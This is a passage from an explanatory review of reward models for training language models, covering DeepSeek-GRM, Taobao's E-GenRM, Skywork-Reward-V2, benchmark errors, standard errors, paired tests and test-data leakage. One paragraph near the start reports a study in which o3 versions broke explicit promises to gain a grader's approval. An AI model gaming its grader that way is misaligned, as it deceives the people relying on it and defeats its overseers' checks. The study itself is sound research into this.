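These rewards shape the final model indirectly. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate specialists for different domains, then trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of more than ten of them. The report calls the scoring highly robust and the performance superior, but its description of the reward model does not compare it with a scalar reward model or a separate judge. It also does not explain how the judgements become numbers. A network that judges its own responses could overlook errors it made in writing them, so any correction has to come from the rubrics and human annotations.

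Training can also teach a policy to aim for the judge's approval instead of what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and changed their beliefs about the grader. A version from late in training broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The difference was much smaller for an earlier version (40% against 24%).

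Other developers also use written criteria in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though the reports often give few details. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue.

#### A live test on Taobao

The most detailed account of a deployed system comes from Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, built a reward model for its shopping assistant, which answers more than 100,000 queries a day. The model reads the shopper's history and two possible responses, writes weighted criteria, and scores both responses on each one. A program then calculates a total for response *j*:

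$$s_j = \sum_{k} w_k \, v_{j,k}$$

Here *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k* and *v_{j,k}* is the response's score on it. Suppose a shopper wants a hairdryer, and the criteria are noise (weighted 0.5), price (0.3) and weight (0.2). A response that scores 8, 6 and 5 gets a total of 6.8, and one that scores 6, 9 and 7 gets 7.1. The second wins although it scores lower on noise, the most important criterion. DeepSeek-GRM, by contrast, does not use its criterion weights in any calculation.

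To make training data, the team traced shopping histories backwards from each purchase and built pairs of responses. The preferred response matched what the shopper did next, while the other had one deliberate flaw, such as a false product fact, or recommended a product the shopper had considered but not bought. The team first trained the reward model to imitate judgements by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward for the right choice and a smaller one for factual claims supported by the evidence. In tests on a 9-billion-parameter version, removing the reward for the right choice lowered accuracy by 19.0 points, and removing the reward for factual claims lowered it by 3.0.

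The 27-billion-parameter version chose correctly in 82.6% of 373 shopping decisions labelled by experts, and in 87.4% when it could look up product information. A Bradley–Terry model trained from the same base model on the same preference data reached 66.2%. The 16-point gap probably overstates the advantage of written judgement, because the training set had only a few thousand examples. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller scalar model trained on millions of general preferences, reached 76.9% without any of the team's shopping data.

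Sun and colleagues then used the 27-billion-parameter model to train the shopping assistant. In a 14-day live test against a control version, the share of conversations that gave effective help rose by 1.39 percentage points (p = 0.043) and the satisfaction rate by 2.33 points (p = 0.008). The time within which 99% of responses arrived fell by 17.9%.

The live test did not include an assistant trained with a different reward model, so it measures the benefit of the training as a whole. An offline evaluation compared reward models by using them to train the assistant with GRPO. The assistant's average score rose from 0.653 to 0.728 with E-GenRM and to 0.715 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general Google model that experts had calibrated as a judge. Using Gemini therefore produced more than four-fifths of the gain from E-GenRM, without the specialised training that E-GenRM received.

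## Checking a claim that one reward model outperforms another

A claim that one reward model outperforms another can be about the finished model or the method used to train it. Someone choosing a reward model to download only needs to know which one judges better. A claim about a method is harder to support because the models being compared should differ only in that method. Liu and colleagues make both kinds of claim for DeepSeek-GRM, reporting that their training method beats existing methods and that the resulting model beats strong public models. Their paper gives enough detail to check both.

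### DeepSeek-GRM's results by benchmark

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built four competing models from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B. The results in the last column come from 32 judgements per item, which a second 27-billion-parameter model filtered.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | PairRM | CLoud | LLM-as-a-judge | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
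| RewardBench | 81.7 | 87.1 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE preference | 68.3 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE correctness | 66.7 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

With one judgement, DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9 and the Bradley–Terry model averages 68.6. DeepSeek-GRM scores 4.3 points higher on RewardBench and 11.1 higher on RMB, but 3.6 lower on PPE preference and 6.9 lower on PPE correctness. Even with 32 filtered judgements, it scores below the Bradley–Terry model on both parts of PPE.

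With two wins and two losses, the average depends on how much each benchmark counts. The largest win, on RMB, comes entirely from harmlessness:

| Part of RMB | Bradley–Terry | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Helpfulness, lists | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 51.0 | 76.1 |
| Harmlessness, lists | 33.6 | 57.0 |

The scalar model is slightly better on helpfulness but does no better than guessing on the harmlessness pairs. Without the harmlessness items, it would lead the four-benchmark average by about two points. But PPE supplies two of the four scores, and counting it as one benchmark would increase DeepSeek-GRM's lead from 1.3 points to 3.4. A developer who wants one model to judge both safety and helpfulness has good reason to prefer DeepSeek-GRM, while one who checks safety separately might choose the scalar model.

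More than half of the scalar model's biggest lead, 6.9 points on PPE correctness, also comes from one subject, programming. The scalar model scores 68.8 on the programming pairs, and DeepSeek-GRM scores 50.1. Without those pairs, the lead falls to about 4 points. A rule that always prefers the shorter response would score about 69 on the programming pairs, so the scalar model may have learned little more than a preference for short code.

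The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the method. DeepSeek-GRM's training included 1.07 million general instruction examples, while the paper's description of the Bradley–Terry model mentions only preference data. This difference in data might explain the Bradley–Terry model's poor harmlessness scores. Its scalar form does not seem to be the cause, because an 8-billion-parameter scalar model that Skywork released in 2024 scored 56.8 on the harmlessness lists, almost the same as DeepSeek-GRM's 57.0.

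#### Errors in the tables

The RewardBench totals for Bradley–Terry and PairRM may be swapped. If so, DeepSeek-GRM's lead over the Bradley–Terry model disappears. The RMB results don't show which of the two is better, because both do badly on harmlessness.

The same results contain another error. CLoud and LLM-as-a-judge have identical scores in all four categories but different overall scores, 82.0 and 83.4. Averaging the category scores takes a minute and reveals both errors.

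#### Extra judgements and ties

The public models in the comparison are harder to beat. With one judgement, DeepSeek-GRM scores 69.9, below Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (70.5) and GPT-4o (71.3). With 32 unfiltered judgements it reaches 71.0, still slightly below GPT-4o. It beats every public model listed only when a second model filters the judgements, which raises its score to 72.8. The claim that it outperforms existing models therefore depends on comparing 32 judgements and a second model with a single run of each other model.

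The comparison also depends on how ties are scored. DeepSeek-GRM gives whole-number scores, which often tie, and Liu and colleagues break ties at random, so a tied pair counts as half correct on average. If a tenth of the pairs tied, counting ties as errors would lower DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by five percentage points. The same change would barely affect a scalar model's accuracy because its scores rarely tie.

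### Baselines that change between papers

The DeepSeek-GRM paper lists GPT-4o at 57.6 on PPE correctness, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper lists it at 67.1. With the Skywork paper's figures, GPT-4o's average on the same four benchmarks rises from 71.3 to 73.8, which is higher than DeepSeek-GRM's best result.

The difference probably comes from the prompt. PPE's developers tested language models with two judging prompts, one from AlpacaEval and one from Arena-Hard. The middle columns below show the published results for each prompt, with correctness averaged over the five subjects.

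| Judge and benchmark | DeepSeek's figure | AlpacaEval prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Skywork's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, preference | 67.1 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preference | 65.3 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctness | 58.8 | 58.8 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o, correctness | 57.6 | – | – | 67.1 |

DeepSeek's figures match those obtained with the AlpacaEval prompt wherever a comparison is possible, including for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Skywork's preference figures match those obtained with the Arena-Hard prompt, and its correctness figure for Claude is close. PPE's original correctness results do not include GPT-4o, so the exact origin of that model's two scores is uncertain. In those results, GPT-4o mini scored 56 with the AlpacaEval prompt and 63 with the Arena-Hard prompt, so a large gap between the prompts is plausible for GPT-4o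 as well.

With the Arena-Hard prompt, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the responses, which probably helps most when there is a right answer. The prompt raised Claude's accuracy from 63% to 86% on mathematics, but only from 52% to 54% on programming. DeepSeek therefore compared a model trained for its own judging format with general models using the weaker of two available prompts. Malik and colleagues partly avoid this problem in RewardBench 2 by reporting the better of two prompting methods.

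The next table recalculates the four-benchmark averages with each paper's figures.

| Model | DeepSeek's figures | Skywork's figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | – | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, filtered | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 69.3 | 69.3 |

DeepSeek-GRM ranks first in DeepSeek's figures but third in Skywork's, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. INF-ORM, a scalar model from 2024, scores higher than DeepSeek-GRM but is not in DeepSeek's comparison. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 60.2 on RMB in DeepSeek's paper and 69.5 in Skywork's. The lower score puts it last among the public models in DeepSeek's comparison, while the higher score is above DeepSeek-GRM's single-judgement score. Neither paper gives a reason for the difference, and it can't be due to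 the judging prompt because scalar models don't use one.

#### RM-Bench scores that disagree

The same problem affects RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues, who developed the fast-slow model, published baselines that often differ from Skywork's:

| Model | Skywork's figure | Wu and colleagues' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 64.7 | 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
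| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 72.1 | 68.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 61.0 |

InternLM2-20B-Reward is 7.4 points ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in one column and 3.8 points behind it in the other.

The lower score for that Skywork model, 64.7, is probably a mistake. It is the average of 70.5 in the easy setting, 74.2 in the normal one and 49.3 in the hard one. Every other model in Skywork's comparison does better in the easy setting, where the right response also has the more elaborate style, than in the normal one. If the easy score were 92.8, in line with similar models, the average would be exactly 72.1, the higher score. The best standard model in the next generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores 92.8 overall, so its apparent gain is 28.1 points with the lower score as the baseline and 20.7 with the higher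 one.

Some differences are copying errors. DeepSeek's main results give DeepSeek-GRM an RMB score of 69.0 with 32 unfiltered judgements, but the detailed results give 69.7, and only 69.7 fits the published average. Skywork's comparison repeats the 69.0. Wu and colleagues' comparison lists 69.0 as DeepSeek-GRM's JudgeBench score. It also lists 56.5 as Gemini 1.5 Pro's JudgeBench score, which matches that model's RMB score in DeepSeek's paper, so both numbers were probably copied into the wrong column.

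A model's name may also cover several versions. In an early list by Malik and colleagues, a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 67.7 on RewardBench 2, nearly 12 points below the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro in their newer list.

### How much a score could vary by chance

A benchmark contains only some of the queries that its builders could have chosen. With a different selection, the same reward model would get a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, it is

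$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

RewardBench 2's instruction-following domain has 160 items. For a model that gets 40% right, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160), or 3.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 32% to 48%. In the early list by Malik and colleagues, 23 of the 25 models score within that interval, between 33.1% and 46.9%.

RewardBench 2's overall score is the average of six domain scores, and its standard error is

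$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_6^2}$$

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, this gives about 1.1 points:

| Domain | Items | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| Instruction following | 160 | 66.2 | 3.7 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 |
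| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 | 1.1 |

The figure is approximate because the Ties score combines two tests and is not a plain accuracy. The three smallest domains contain about a quarter of the items but contribute about 90% of the average's variance. Adding a few hundred items to those domains would make the average much more precise, while adding them to Focus would hardly improve it.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If two models' errors were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

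$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

The standard error of the difference between two leading models' scores on RewardBench 2 is about 1.5 points, so a lead needs to be about 3 points to be clear at the 95% level. Skywork (84.1) is clearly ahead of LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (80.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5), but not clearly ahead of LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (82.1). LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b is not clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro either.

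The ranking is even less informative further down. The top eight models in Malik and colleagues' early list score between 75.3 and 77.2, and this test does not distinguish between any of them. The scores of eight equally good models with independent errors of this size would typically span about 3 points by chance. The actual span is smaller, at 1.9 points, as expected when all the models answer the same items.

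The standard error formula fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, got all 42 of JudgeBench's programming pairs right, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model with a true accuracy of 93% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 42 right.

#### Large benchmarks and related items

The preference half of PPE has 16,038 pairs, so the standard error at an accuracy of 65% is about 0.4 points. The Bradley–Terry model's 3.6-point lead over DeepSeek-GRM on that half is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

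The standard error is harder to estimate for the correctness half because its 12,775 pairs come from only 2,555 queries, five per query, and a reward model's errors on pairs from the same query are probably correlated. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 points if all the pairs are independent. It rises to 1.0 points in the worst case, where the model always gets all five pairs for a query right or all five wrong. The true value lies in between. The scalar model's 6.9-point lead is clear even in the worst case.

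By a similarly cautious estimate, the standard error of the gap between DeepSeek-GRM and the Bradley–Terry model on the four-benchmark average is about half a point. The published 1.3-point lead is therefore probably not due to the choice of test items. The weighting of the benchmarks and the possible mix-up of totals are stronger reasons to doubt the lead, and adding test items would not resolve either.

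Standard errors of this kind also leave out variation between training runs. In most papers, each model is trained once, and another run with the data in a different random order might score differently. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that one gain of 0.1 points could be due to such randomness. Models trained with two versions of J1's reward that should have been equivalent under GRPO differed by 2.6 points on RM-Bench.

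According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, PPE has 12 metrics and 12 domains. A developer who searches that many results can usually find one in which a new model leads. A lead is more convincing if the developer chose the metric in advance.

### Comparing two models on the same items

The 3-point threshold is often too strict because it doesn't account for both models judging the same items. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect the two scores equally, so they don't help to decide which model is better. A paired test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

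If only model A is right on *b* items and only model B is right on *c* items, McNemar's test calculates

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. In two invented comparisons, each on 500 items, model A scores 80% and model B scores 77%:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 375 | 25 | 10 | 90 | 2.5 |
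| Second comparison | 330 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 1.3 |

The 3-point lead is significant in the first comparison because the models rarely disagree, and A is usually right when they do. In the second comparison the models disagree often, so chance could easily produce a difference of 15 items. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points for both comparisons, which makes the lead non-significant in each.

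RewardBench 2 needs a slightly different method because its score is an average over domains. A researcher can randomly sample items from each domain with replacement, recalculate both models' averages on the new samples and record the difference. Repeating this several thousand times gives a range for the lead. For PPE correctness, the researcher should sample whole queries instead of individual pairs, so that pairs from the same query stay together.

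A paired comparison might change the verdict on the top two models in the RewardBench 2 list. Skywork's 2.0-point lead over LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b would be significant if the sampling errors in their averages had a correlation above about 0.54. That is possible because both models are tested on the same questions, but calculating the correlation requires each model's result on every question, not just the published averages. Malik and colleagues have released the benchmark's data and code, so anyone can produce these results for a model with public weights.

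Most papers report only totals, so a paired test requires running the models again. Publishing a file that shows which of each model's verdicts were right and wrong would take almost no effort, and would also expose errors such as the swapped totals.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

A reward model can score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the test queries. If a fraction *f* of the items leaked into its training data and the model learned all of their labels, an accuracy of *a* on the other items would produce a score of

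$$a + f(1 - a)$$

If a tenth of the items leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 65% would score 68.5%, while one with a true accuracy of 93% would score 93.7%. Leakage adds less when the model would get most items right anyway, but a gain of 0.7 points can still change the order at the top of a ranking where scores are close.

The best-known case, mentioned earlier, is the overlap between RewardBench and the first version of Skywork's preference data. Skywork removed the overlapping pairs from the second version and trained the same two base models on each version, which gives a rough idea of how much the overlap mattered:

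| Base model | Benchmark | First version of the data | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench 2 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

RewardBench scores rose by about half a point after the overlap was removed, a change that could be due to chance. This suggests that the overlap gave these models little advantage, though it does not show that overlap is harmless in general. A dataset can share a query with a benchmark but contain different responses, which would help a model less than seeing the test pair.

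DeepSeek-GRM was trained on the second, cleaned version. It was also trained on the training part of MATH, and PPE correctness contains other MATH problems. This makes the test more similar to DeepSeek-GRM's training data than to that of a model trained without MATH, though it isn't leakage if the problems are different. Liu and colleagues don't mention searching their training data for overlap with the benchmarks, and outsiders can't do this search because some of the data is internal.

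Liu, Zeng and colleagues searched Skywork-Reward-V2's training data for overlap and allowed none in the human-checked data. About 23% of the pairs flagged in the first round were false alarms. But such a search covers only the reward model's training data. The base model's original training data may have included public test questions and their answers.

#### Shared data and shared weaknesses

A problem in a popular dataset can spread to many reward models. On RewardBench, 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, and most of the leaders were earlier Skywork models or their derivatives. Their high scores are therefore much weaker evidence than high scores from 20 independently built models would be.

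A high RewardBench score does not guarantee high scores on other benchmarks. One model in this group, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a variant of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, scores 94.4 on RewardBench but only 52.3 on PPE preference, 54.8 on PPE correctness and 53.4 on RMB in the same evaluation. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an 8-billion-parameter model, scores almost ten points lower on RewardBench but beats it on the other three. Leakage is one possible explanation. QRM-Gemma-2-27B also does well on RewardBench 2 (76.7), whose queries were mostly new, so its developers may have tuned it to a style of test that both versions share. The evaluators may also have run the model incorrectly, since scores for the related Skywork model differ between papers.

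Even if a benchmark uses new queries, they can end up in the training data of later models once it is released. Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, so developers of later models could have trained on it, deliberately or by accident. A model's score is therefore easier to trust if the model predates the benchmark's release.

### The same checks applied to Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues claim that Skywork-Reward-V2 outperforms recent generative reward models. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama version beats DeepSeek-GRM's best results on all four shared benchmarks, by margins from 6.0 points on RewardBench to 20.2 points on PPE correctness.

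The result holds however these benchmarks are weighted, and the gaps are too large to come from sampling error. The comparison also gives DeepSeek-GRM an advantage, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues used its scores with 32 judgements, although their table does not mention this. The claim about the finished model is therefore much better supported than DeepSeek's claim.

The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 82.6 on RM-Bench, slightly below two generative models, J1-Llama-70B (82.7) and the best version of RM-R1 (83.9). The lead over generative models therefore depends partly on the base model. Many of the generative models also lack scores on several benchmarks, so they have no seven-benchmark average to compare.

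JudgeBench may exaggerate some of the gaps. J1-Llama-8B scores 42.0 and the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 80.0, but these scores are not directly comparable if J1's follows the benchmark's stricter rule for language models. o3-mini at high effort scores higher than Skywork's model, so the claim does not extend to general reasoning models used as judges.

The results are weak evidence about whether scalar scoring is a better method, because the models' training data differed so much. A fair test would be to train a generative model on Skywork's data, starting from the same Llama model.

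Wu and colleagues' fast-slow model comes closer to such a test because it uses the same base model as Skywork's Qwen3-8B version. Its average over three benchmarks is slightly higher because of its RM-Bench score (87.9 against 82.6), but it scores lower on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

With so few benchmarks, the average again depends on which ones the developers include. The two models also learned from very different amounts of data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method either.

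### Questions to ask about any such claim

1. Does the claim concern a finished model or a method? If it concerns a method, did the rivals have the same base model and training data?
2. Which benchmarks and domains produce the lead, and would it survive a different weighting?
3. Did each model get the same number of judgements, and did any have help from a second model or a reference answer?
4. Where does each baseline score come from, and do the model version, the prompt and the rule for ties match?
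5. Are any strong rivals missing from the comparison?
6. Is the lead larger than the margin of error in a paired test, and does it reappear when the developers repeat the training?
7. Did the developers search for test queries in their training data, including datasets they took from others?
8. Has anyone used both reward models to train the same policy, or to choose among its responses, and compared the results?
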